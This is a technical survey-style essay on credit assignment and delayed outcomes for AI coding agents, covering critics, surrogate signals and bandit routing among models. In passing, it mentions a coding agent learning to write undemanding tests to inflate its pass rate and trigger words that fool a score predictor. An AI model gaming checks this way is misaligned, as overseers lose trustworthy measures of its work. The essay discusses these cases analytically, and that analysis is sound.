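Even with a perfect record of incidents, the shop wouldn't know which action to penalise. Attribution, also called credit assignment, means deciding which action deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. Delay makes this harder because more people and programs can affect the result in the meantime. The type check ran five seconds after the edit, when nothing else had changed. By the time the billing job failed, three weeks of other people's work and new orders had gone into the same system.

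### One incident with several causes

Suppose that, besides asking for a clearer name, the reviewer had added another column to the agent's index. The billing job has eight hours to finish before customers arrive in the morning, and last month it took 6.5 hours. This month a surge in orders adds 0.8 hours, the agent's index adds 0.6 and the reviewer's column adds 0.4, so the job takes 8.3 hours and overruns.

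The job would have taken 7.5 hours without the surge, 7.9 without the reviewer's column, and 7.3 without the index (removing the index would also have removed the column). Removing any one of the three would have prevented the incident, so each is a cause in the ordinary sense. Penalising each of them in full would count one incident three times.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers some methods that divide the blame by Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is what it adds to the outcome, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. The job overruns only when all three factors are present, so each gets a third of the blame, and the agent's reward would be −0.33 instead of −1.

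To find the running times in this example, the shop would have to restore the database and run the job again with each factor removed. Zhang shows that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if everything else about the two runs follows the same rules. Replaying the same conversation to the model is not enough, because that doesn't restore the database.

Logs alone may not even be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent adds an index to half of the tables it works on, for reasons the log doesn't record, and nothing ever goes wrong. If the indexed tables would have failed without an index and the others would have been fine either way, adding indexes helps. If the indexed tables would have been fine either way and the others would have failed with an index, adding indexes hurts on average. The log is the same in both cases. Zhang uses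 a case of this form to prove that no method can recover the sign of the effect from such a log, however many runs it contains.

### From a fix to the commit that caused the fault

Engineers rarely replay an incident this way. They usually start from the fix and work backwards. The SZZ algorithm, published in 2005, finds the commits that last changed the lines a fix deleted. Risse and Böhme (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that the algorithm finds nothing when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing input check.

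SZZ had an F1 score of 0.54 on bug fixes in the Linux kernel, where developers often note which commit introduced the bug. F1 combines the share of identified commits that are correct with the share of bug-introducing commits found. The best method from 2025 reached 0.64. Risse and Böhme raised the score to 0.81 by giving a language-model agent the fix and the history of every file it changed, and letting the agent search that history for the commit that introduced the bug. An earlier version of their agent also scored 0.81 on fixes published after its model's training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result. However, that version scored only 0.60 on a set of Apache projects.

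These methods could still attribute the shop's incident to the wrong change. If the team repairs it by making the billing job write in smaller batches, the fix touches only the billing code. SZZ would then attribute the incident to whoever wrote that code, perhaps years ago. The history of the billing files wouldn't include the agent's index either. *AgentSZZ* (2026) lets an agent investigate the whole project and reports its largest gains where the fault and the fix are in different files. But it leaves for future work how to distinguish commits that introduce a fault from those that only expose one. The index may only have exposed a job that was already close to its limit.

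After finding the right commit, the team still needs to know which agent session produced it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording which conversation and model produced each range of lines, with a separate label for AI-written code that a person edited. It doesn't yet specify how to keep these records accurate when programmers merge or rearrange a project's history.

### From a pull request to a session: the OpenHands critic

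Wang and colleagues did this kind of tracing on a large scale, using conversations from OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. They wanted to train a critic, a model that predicts from the record of an agent's work whether it succeeded. Each outcome applied to a whole pull request, which can contain work from several sessions as well as people's own edits.

The researchers assigned these outcomes to segments, each covering the agent's work on one request. When an agent creates a commit, the command's output includes the commit's identifier. They matched these identifiers to the commits in each pull request, which linked the pull request to the segments that produced its commits. If the evidence was ambiguous, they left the segment unlabelled.

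This allows two kinds of label. The merge label gives every segment linked to a pull request the same verdict. Survival to merge instead measures how much of a segment's own code lasted:

survival = (the segment's lines still in the final merged change) / (all lines that the segment's commits added or modified)

Suppose the shop's agent writes 20 lines in its first segment. Five of those lines use a name that the reviewer finds unclear, and the agent rewrites them with a clearer one in a later segment. After the merge, the first segment has a survival of 15/20 = 0.75 and the renaming segment has 5/5 = 1. The merge label would be 1 for both.

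Survival distinguishes the two pieces of work, but not always sensibly. The method compares the text of lines, so a renamed variable counts as lost code even if the logic is unchanged. The most successful version of the critic counted a segment as a success only if its survival was exactly 1, so it would have treated the renaming as a success and the work on the query as a failure. The index was still there at the merge, so the lines that caused the incident would get full credit if survival were measured to merge.

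Only 4% of the segments had a survival label and 6% a merge label. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that an observer can judge from the conversation alone. Thirteen describe the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical failures. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the features without seeing the outcomes. The critic, a small Qwen model, learned to predict the features for every segment, and success for the few with a known outcome. The two tasks share most of the model's weights, so learning to predict the features can also affect its predictions of success.

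The features matter much less in real projects than in benchmarks. On SWE-bench, agents that skipped reasonable tests succeeded 21 percentage points less often, but in real projects the difference was only 1 point. Segments from real projects in which the agent kept repeating a failed action did slightly better than average. A user's request to remove or revert the work was the strongest warning sign, with success 13 points lower.

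### How well the critic works

Wang and colleagues measured the critics by AUC, the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They also used the critics to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The last column of the table covers the 148 of 500 tasks that some attempts solved and others didn't.

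| Critic's training | AUC on real outcomes | Solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merge labels | 0.64 (merge) | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 (merge) | 72.1% |
| Survival labels | 0.65 (survival) | 63.6% |
| Survival labels and features | 0.69 (survival) | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmark runs, where tests supplied the labels, were no better than chance at predicting what happened to real work. Adding real outcomes and features helped considerably. On the 148 tasks where the choice of attempt affected the result, choosing with the best critic solved 15.9 percentage points more tasks than choosing at random. Over all 500 tasks, the gain was 4.6 points.

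Part of the gain may come from the critic favouring the stronger model's attempts. When the critic chose among four attempts by the same model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. But choosing among eight attempts leaves more room for improvement than choosing among four, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from favouring the stronger model.

### Is survival a better label than merge?

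Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better label than merge because the critic trained on survival reached an AUC of 0.69, against 0.58 for the critic trained on merge. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) repeats this comparison. But more than half of the gap comes from the merge critic getting worse when the features were added. Without the features, the two critics scored nearly the same, 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merge. Adding them raised the survival critic's AUC by 0.04 and lowered the merge critic's by 0.06.

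The result also depends on how the researchers turned survival into a label. Counting a segment as a success when at least half its lines survived gave an AUC of 0.54, and predicting the exact fraction that survived gave 0.51. Both are below the merge critic's 0.58.

A more basic problem is that each critic predicted a different label. The higher AUC shows that survival was easier to predict from a conversation, at least with that definition and those features, but not that it was more useful to learn. A fair comparison needs a common target, such as the benchmark tasks. On those, the two critics with features were only 1.7 points apart, or two to three tasks out of 148. Without features, the survival critic led by 6.5 points, or about ten tasks. Survival may still be the better label, since a merge depends on much besides the agent's code, but the evidence for this is weak.

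### Whether the fine-tuning gains exceed chance

Wang and colleagues also used the labels to choose training data. They fine-tuned three versions of an open Qwen coding model on 3,673 segments each. The first used segments whose code had survived in full, the second used segments that the critic rated highly, and the third used segments chosen at random. They tested all three on SWE-bench Verified.

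| Training data | Tasks solved out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full survival | 252 | 50.4% |
| Critic's choice | 239 | 47.8% |
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random | 231 | 46.2% |

An agent's score changes from run to run even when the agent stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same benchmark. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 1.5 points and ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2).

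If this model varies as much, and each score comes from a single run, chance would produce a gap of 3.8 points or more about 7% of the time. The gain from survival-selected data is therefore probably real but not established. A gap of 1.2 points would arise by chance more than half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic's choice of data helped. The method that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend implies that three runs of each model would be enough to reliably detect a gap of 3.8 points, but that a gap of 1.2 would need about 25. Repeating the runs still wouldn't show how much the result depends on chance during training.

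### Spreading one reward over many steps

Linking an outcome to a session does not show which of the agent's steps was responsible. Zhang cites a SWE-bench set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The group-comparison method assigns the same advantage to every turn. If all 64 turns influenced the score equally and independently, each would account for 1/64 of its variation. Detecting whether a particular turn helped or hurt would then take about 500 runs, by the same statistical standard as the earlier comparison of incident rates.

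Researchers have long looked for more informative ways to divide a final reward among an agent's steps. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes an earlier critic that passed the final reward back through the run, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step. In a 64-step run, the first step gets 53% of the reward. This assumes that later steps matter more, which is wrong when an agent misreads the task at the start and then does everything else correctly.

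*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning from data how to divide the final reward among the steps. The method trains a model to predict the final reward from the steps so far, and each step receives the change in that prediction as its reward. Suppose a coding agent starts with a predicted 50% chance of success. Opening the right file raises the prediction to 60%, a bad edit lowers it to 20%, and an irrelevant search leaves it unchanged. The run then fails, which lowers the prediction to zero. The steps receive +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.2, which together with the initial 0.5 add up to the actual reward of zero.

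Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward between steps doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the total for each run stays the same. A poor predictor therefore slows learning but doesn't change the policy it aims for. But even a passable predictor of production outcomes would be hard to train, because there are so few incidents to learn from.

A known correct answer can take the place of the trained predictor. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given what the agent has found so far. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The next call earns

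credit = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Suppose one call lowers d from 4 to 2, the next leaves it at 2, and a third raises it to 3. The calls earn 0.69, 0 and −0.41. As with the step rewards from compiler feedback, the total, here log(4/3) ≈ 0.29, depends only on the first and last values of d, so pointless calls add nothing to it. The full method also shares credit with the calls just before a useful one, since a search may help only when the agent opens a result. With this sharing, the guarantee about the total holds only approximately.

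Training with these credits and the final result raised a small Qwen model's score on a search benchmark from 7.2 to 35.6. The lower score is from the untrained model, so the gain doesn't show how much the credits for individual calls contributed. The method would be harder to apply to code, where many patches can be correct and the reference patch may have a low probability even after good work.

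*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead combines credit for the whole run with credit for each step, and weights the two by how improbable the action was under the model. It reports the highest average success rates among the methods it compares, but the tasks were simulated household and shopping tasks.

### Correcting a single turn

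Cursor used a more direct method to train Composer 2.5. When an agent tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message, continues with hundreds of valid calls and may still finish the task. The final reward then contains almost no information about the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then removes the hint and trains the model towards those probabilities for that turn only. The usual reward for the whole run still applies. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, but doesn't report how much it improved the model.

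A team could use the same method for a late outcome. After the incident, the shop could return to the turn where the agent added the index and insert a hint to check which scheduled jobs write to the table. The agent could have followed that advice at the time. The hint "the month-end billing job writes millions of rows to this table" would be worse, because the agent didn't have that information when it made the edit. Training on it could teach the model to avoid indexes in similar situations, including the many where they are harmless.

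Cursor's method requires knowing which turn to correct. A missing tool produces an error at once, but the effects of other mistakes often appear much later. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. Those later steps can look worse than the original error, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick one of them as the cause. Their method passes part of each step's error score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to. With a 9-billion-parameter model, its choice of the decisive step matched the annotators' choice in 23% to 62% of failures, depending on the test set.

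The labels may be doubtful. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each failed run to find the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the work, and the convention is to label the step where it stopped. On their data, a rule that always picks the last step agrees with the labels 67% to 96% of the time, but does little better than chance on the failures that replay can confirm.

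When an agent fails by leaving something out, no single step is clearly the wrong one. The shop's agent never looked up what else writes to the orders table, and it could have done so at any turn before it finished.

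## Using an early signal in place of a late one

A team that can't wait three weeks for production results on each change needs an earlier signal. Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer drug trial may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. An early signal that replaces a late outcome is called a surrogate, and statisticians have worked out when using one leads to the right conclusion.

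### What makes a surrogate valid

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition. Once someone knows the early signal, knowing the treatment as well must not improve their forecast of the final outcome. For an agent, the treatment is its action:

P(late outcome | early signal, action) = P(late outcome | early signal)

The agent can speed up the shop's order page by adding an index or by storing a ready-made copy of each customer's order list. Both changes pass CI, and 2% of all the shop's changes that pass CI cause an incident within 60 days. However, changes like the index cause an incident 5% of the time, compared with 1% for changes like the stored copies. Knowing which change the agent made therefore improves the forecast even when we already know that CI passed, so CI fails Prentice's condition. An agent rewarded for passing CI would learn to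 treat the two changes as equally good.

The shop might fix this with a second early signal, by timing the billing job on a copy of its database after each change. If the risk of an incident depends only on how much the job slows down, then once the shop has timed the job, knowing the kind of change doesn't improve the prediction of that risk.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one number, the late outcome that they predict:

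index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, s the early signals and x whatever was known beforehand, such as the type of task. The prediction comes from older records that contain both early signals and late outcomes. If incidents followed 1% of past changes that barely slowed the billing job and 6% of those that slowed it a lot, the index is 1% for the first kind of change and 6% for the second. A new model that slows the job a lot in 10% of its changes has a predicted incident rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. A model that does so in 30% of its changes has a predicted rate of 2.5%. The shop can compare the two models without waiting for incidents.

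The comparison is correct under three assumptions. The two models must get similar tasks, which random assignment ensures. The early signals must meet Prentice's condition. A given reading must also mean the same now as it did in the old records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. For example, if the orders table has doubled in size since then, a slowdown that used to be harmless may now make the job overrun.

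Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one of four sites and predicted them using records from the other three. Using only the first six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The error is smaller because the index leaves out variation in the late outcome that the early signals don't explain. That variation is only noise if the assumptions hold. If they fail, the estimate is precise but wrong, and researchers can't detect this from the data until late outcomes arrive for the new programme.

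### Good predictors that fail

An early signal can predict the late outcome well and still be an invalid substitute for it. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 90% of its changes pass CI first time and 1% cause an incident. On hard tasks, 50% pass first time and 5% cause an incident. Among tasks of equal difficulty, passing first time is unrelated to the risk of an incident. Across all tasks, though, the incident rate is 2.4% for changes that passed first time and 4.3% for the rest. If a team trained the agent until every change passed first time, the incident rate would still be the overall average of 3%, not the 2.4% the team might expect, because the tasks would be just as hard.

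Here difficulty is a hidden cause of both signals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes this from a second failure, in which the action affects the late outcome without acting through the early signal, as the shop's index did. Either failure can produce the "surrogate paradox", where a change improves the early signal but worsens the late outcome.

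Optimising for an early signal can also weaken its link to the later outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait gets clicks without making anyone want the product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar example from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. A platform notices that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending notifications every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts later activity as it did. Similarly, when a coding agent learns to write undemanding tests, its pass rate becomes a weaker sign that the code works.

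Sigerson and colleagues also list cases where the early and late results had opposite signs. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

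The workshop's participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare, and the best evidence for this comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) predicted each test's 63-day result from its first 14 days. The prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the early prediction, 79% also passed at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of the changes worth launching and none that turned out to be significantly harmful.

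This is less reassuring for production incidents. Most of the tests showed no significant effect, so the two readings often matched only in showing none. The 63-day average also included the first 14 days. An incident has no such early version, because the shop can't learn anything about its month-end billing job from two quiet weeks. Sigerson and colleagues say that early versions of a measure tend to work badly for rare, one-off events.

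How a team uses early data also matters. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the goal was to raise revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on a surrogate index detectably beat the status quo, but one trained directly on revenue from the first six months did not.

### Learning through early states

A learner can also work out the link between early signals and late outcomes as it goes. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, split each forecast into two parts:

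P(outcome | item) = Σ P(outcome | z) × P(z | item)

The sum runs over the possible early signals z. The learner can update P(z | item) as soon as early signals arrive. Estimating P(outcome | z) requires late outcomes, but the learner can pool them across all items, so data from earlier items helps it predict the outcome of a new one. In the worst case, a forecaster's regret grows with the delay multiplied by the number of items if it ignores early signals, but only with the delay plus the number of items if it splits the prediction this way.

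Mann and colleagues tested this by forecasting whether GitHub projects would receive at least three commits in the next three weeks. The early signal was the number of commits in the first week. After four and a half weeks, the researchers switched from quiet projects to active ones. The forecasters that used the early signal recovered about 2.5 weeks sooner than the one that waited for outcomes. But the switch also changed how commits in the first week related to commits in the next two, so the simplest forecaster that used the early signal remained less accurate than a version that also used late outcomes to learn a correction for each kind of project.

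*Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) extends the idea to bandit problems in which conditions change abruptly. Each action leads at once to one of S visible states, such as "passed CI but slowed the billing job", and the state determines the odds of the late outcome. A learner that ignores the states has to wait out the delay again after every change in conditions. If the odds attached to each state never change, a learner that uses the states loses reward to the delay only once, in an amount of about S times the delay.

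This could make a large difference for the router with a three-week delay and new models every six weeks. Over 50,000 tasks, or a little under three years, there would be 25 generations of models. Ignoring constants, the loss from the delay would be 25 × 1,000 = 25,000 without early states and 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 with four of them. The router would still have to learn how often each new model reaches each state, but it could start learning this immediately.

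Vernade and colleagues also ran simulations that broke their assumption. In some rounds, the state was random and the outcome depended directly on the action. In a stable setting without delay, their method still worked when this happened in 10% of rounds. At 30%, it failed if the direct effects changed which action was best. With delays and changing conditions, it clearly beat methods that ignored the states when few rounds broke the assumption, but at 50% none of the methods worked.

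Esposito and colleagues settle when early states help in the worst case. If an opponent can change what each state leads to, the bound remains of order √((K + d)T), as though there were no states. If each state leads to late outcomes at fixed odds, the part of the bound that grows with the number of tasks falls to

√((K + min(S, d))T)

With four models, four states, a delay of 1,000 decisions and 10,000 tasks, this is about 280, compared with 3,170 without states. But the 280 leaves out a further loss of order (d + 1)√S, about 2,000 here, which Esposito and colleagues prove a learner can't avoid if there are enough tasks.

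| Delay, in decisions | Tasks | Bound without early states | Four states: part that grows with tasks | Four states: part set by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,020 | 280 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,170 | 280 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,700 | 2,830 | 2,000 |

The early states help more when the router is used for many times longer than the delay. At two tasks an hour, the million tasks in the last row would take 57 years. A larger company would finish them sooner, but it would also make proportionally more decisions during the delay. With a three-week delay and seven months of use, the early states therefore give only a modest gain.

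The algorithm behind the bound is a wrapper around an ordinary method for delayed bandits. The ordinary method picks a model, and the router sees which state the resulting change reaches. If the router already has at least d late outcomes for that state, it immediately gives the method an estimate of the state's average loss in place of the real result. Otherwise, it waits d rounds and then gives the method an estimate that includes the outcomes received in the meantime.

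With a delay of 1,000, the router needs 1,000 late outcomes for each state. If the four states were equally common, collecting them would take about 5,000 tasks, or three and a half months. In the worst case, the router might have to wait in 8,000 of its 10,000 rounds.

More states would describe each change more fully, making Prentice's condition easier to meet, but the router would take longer to learn what each one leads to. In simulations by Esposito and colleagues, the advantage of using states shrank as their number rose from 4 to 12. With 14 states and a delay of only 4 rounds, using them was worse than ignoring them. A second version of the algorithm avoids this by ignoring the states until the accumulated delay is large enough to justify using them. A team with good records could shorten the learning time by starting from past incident rates for each state, but only if those rates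 also apply to the new models.

### Combining early and late signals

Most teams will have some late outcomes as well as early signals, and the simplest way to use both is a gate. The gate rejects changes that fail an early check, so only the rest go on to have a late outcome. This suits checks that rarely reject good work, such as compilers. But a gate doesn't rank the changes that pass, and late outcomes can't reveal which good changes it rejected, because those changes never reach production. To find the gate's false-negative rate, a team has to examine some of the rejected changes in another way.

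A weighted sum combines both signals into one reward, for example +1 for passing CI and −10 for an incident. If a coding habit raises the pass rate from 85% to 90% but doubles the incident rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, it adds 0.05 to the average reward and subtracts 0.04, so training favours it. With a penalty of −100, the same habit would lower the average reward by 0.35. The weights determine how many failed builds are as bad as one incident, so the team has to choose them based on how much harm an incident does.

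Another method trains a fast model to predict the late outcome and keeps correcting it as real outcomes arrive. OpenHands' critic is a predictor of this kind. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) used continually corrected predictions to train agents that build machine-learning systems. Testing one of these agents' solutions can require training a new model, so a language model predicted the score instead. The researchers actually ran about 10% of the groups of attempts and used the results to map predicted scores to true ones, updating the map at every step. They gave the real results more weight when the predictions were less accurate.

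The table shows the results for an agent with 9 billion parameters. The scores are average percentiles on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions.

| Source of the reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and real runs, uncorrected | Not reported | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Predictions and real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

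Mixing the two sources without the correction gave worse results than using real runs alone, so most of the benefit came from the correction. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for training on biased predictions, but it includes an error that neither longer training nor smaller steps can remove, which is why correction matters. Under their theory, the corrected method should eventually match training on real runs, but the theory doesn't explain why it did better.

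Real outcomes in this experiment took a lot of resources to obtain but arrived without delay, so the correction always reflected the current agent. With a three-week delay, it would reflect an older one. The map also gives the same corrected score to any two solutions with the same predicted score, so it can't distinguish honest work from a trick that gets an equally high predicted score, such as the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

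The fourth approach is to check a small random sample carefully and use it to correct many cheap verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings that language models evaluate. In its basic form, the estimate is

average cheap verdict on all changes + average of (true verdict − cheap verdict) on the audited changes

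For example, suppose an AI reviewer approves 78% of 10,000 changes, and experienced engineers audit a random 400 of the 10,000. The AI reviewer approved 316 of those 400 (79%), but the engineers judge only 280 (70%) to be good. The AI reviewer's approval rate was 9 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 9 points from 78% gives an estimate that 69% of all 10,000 changes are good.

If the AI reviewer wrongly approved 44 of the audited changes and wrongly rejected 8, the standard error of the combined estimate is about 1.8 points. The audit alone would give 70% with a standard error of 2.3 points, and would need about 660 changes to be as precise. The uncorrected 78% is by far the worst of the three estimates, even though it has the smallest standard error, at 0.4 points.

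Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same false precision. They used a cheap language-model judge to compare five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted verdicts. The judge's uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With trusted verdicts on only 5% of the data, the corrected method ranked 99% of the pairs of configurations correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost.

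They also audited each configuration separately. A correction learned from one configuration worked for three others but failed for a fifth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful. The audit flagged the fifth, whose predicted scores were 0.31 too high on average. Such an audit is a practical test of whether a surrogate still works for a new model, but it checks only the average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Because the trusted verdicts also came from a language model, the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts what users think months later.

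The shop could apply the method to late outcomes by following a random sample of changes closely for 60 days. The sample has to be random because the incidents engineers happen to trace are not typical of all changes. It also has to be large if the outcome is as rare as an incident. This kind of audit works better with more common outcomes, or with a demanding test that reveals faults before they cause an incident.

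### When waiting pays

Whether to wait for a late verdict depends on how many mistakes it would correct and how long the corrected choice would remain useful. Consider a router choosing between two models, and define

- e₁ and e₂ as the chances that the early and the late verdict pick the worse model
- Δ as the average loss per task from using the worse model
- L as the number of tasks before conditions change
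- w as the number of tasks before the late verdict is ready, including the time to collect enough outcomes
- C as the cost of getting the late verdict, in the same units as the loss

The router can follow the early verdict in the meantime, so the late one affects only the last L − w tasks. On each of those it saves (e₁ − e₂) × Δ on average. Getting it pays if

(e₁ − e₂) × Δ × (L − w) > C

Suppose one model causes incidents in 1% of tasks and the other in 2%, so Δ is 0.01 incidents per task, and choosing by the early checks selects the worse model 30% of the time. The router splits 500 tasks evenly between the models and waits another 1,000 tasks for the outcomes, which makes w 1,500. Choosing by those outcomes still selects the worse model about 18% of the time, because there are so few incidents to count. The even split also adds one incident on average, because it sends half of the 500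 tasks to the worse model instead of an expected 30%.

If new models arrive after 2,000 tasks, the late verdict prevents 0.12 × 0.01 × 500 = 0.6 incidents, too few to justify it. If the models stay in use for 10,000 tasks, it prevents about ten, easily enough to justify it. Even a perfect late verdict has no value if conditions change before it arrives. There is also no reason to wait for a late verdict that is no more accurate than the early one, for example because it is often attributed to the wrong change.

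When a choice is hard to undo, such as an update to a model's weights, the team has to keep using the old version while it waits. C includes whatever the team loses by doing so. If the old version is safer, this part of C is negative, which favours waiting. Δ also has to include rare, expensive failures, such as a checkout that stops working.

Zhang and colleagues did a similar calculation for Netflix. Because the early prediction finds 65% of the changes worth launching, the company would need about 1.5 times as many two-week tests to get the same benefit as from two-month tests. The shorter cycle allows up to four times as many. They conclude that faster testing is probably better, assuming that further tests cost little and the additional ideas are as good as the first ones.

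A team can't estimate e₁ from early signals alone. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and that a surrogate may work for one kind of change but mislead for another. So even a team that decides not to wait has to follow some of its changes to the end, and do so again when it starts using a new agent.

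## What a routing policy can learn from each signal

Each time a provider replaces a model, a router has to choose where to send the next task before anyone has seen the new model's late outcomes. Theorists call this a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner gets a description of each task before it chooses. The router turns the task into n features, such as its length and whether it involves a database. It then picks one of K models and later receives the reward for that model alone.

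A common method, LinUCB, fits a weight to every feature for every model and picks the model with the highest

estimated reward + α × uncertainty of the estimate

The second term leads the router to try models it has little data on, and α sets how strongly.

### How routing differs from training a model

The shop's router has four options, and learning from a result changes at most a few thousand numbers in a fraction of a second. If the update was a mistake, the shop can restore the old numbers. Late results also stay useful longer than they do in weight training, because a three-week-old result for model B is still evidence about model B, whichever version of the router chose it. But once the provider replaces B, most of that evidence is about a model the router can no longer use.

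*Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) treats each routing choice as a single step with an immediate reward, so its training method "does not need to account for long-term consequences". That is reasonable for separate chat questions, but in a software project a model's untidy code stays in the codebase and can make the next task harder for whichever model gets it. A bandit, as this single-step approach is called, can still use a late reward for the task itself, such as a penalty if the change needs rework, but it leaves out effects on other tasks.

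### Learning from one result at a time

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a router called BaRP that receives only the chosen model's result. Its reward is

r = w₁ × quality − w₂ × cost

Quality and cost each range from 0 to 1, and their weights add up to 1. BaRP receives the weights with each prompt, so an operator can shift it towards cheaper models without retraining.

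On five question sets similar to its training data, BaRP averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using GPT-4, the largest model, and 65.4% for the best router trained on every model's answers. On three unfamiliar sets, BaRP scored 66.1% and GPT-4 scored 64.5%. Across all eight sets, BaRP cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4.

BaRP's lead over GPT-4 on the familiar questions came entirely from one of the five sets, where it scored 43.0% against 29.2%. Their averages on the other four were practically equal. The models date from 2023. The experiment simulated live feedback from logs that contained every model's result, and training went through these logs 100 times, drawing a model again each time. BaRP could therefore learn from several models' results on the same prompt, whereas a live router gets only one.

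*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from learning from one result per prompt. The router chose among ten models and was judged by a benchmark score that combines accuracy and price. Always choosing one cheap model scored 70.3, while four bandit methods scored between 69.8 and 70.7. The training set had 5,000 prompts, or about 500 results per model if the router spread them evenly, and the router had to learn weights for 424 features for each model.

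The score rose to 72.1 when the routing policy learned first from the scores of all ten models on a separate set of prompts, and then from single results. Some of that gain may come from the additional prompts. Choosing the best model for every prompt would have scored 8.6 points higher, at 80.7.

These routers use only the request. *SWE-Router* (2026) lets a cheap model start a software task, then uses its first steps to decide whether a stronger model should take over. This method beat the best competitor by at least 12 percentage points on the paper's overall routing score. The first steps can include compiler errors and failed tests, so the fastest signals are useful before the router makes its choice as well as after.

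### How many verdicts a router needs

Somebody has to pay for most verdicts, whether in computing or in a reviewer's time. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that handles T tasks but can get verdicts on only m of them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove a regret bound of order

n × T × √(K/m)

Quadrupling the number of verdicts therefore halves the bound. If each verdict covers all K models instead of one, the K disappears from the formula.

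They simulated 60,000 tasks with six models and 40 features, and measured this regret:

| Tasks with a verdict | Only the chosen model's result | All six models' results |
|---|---|---|
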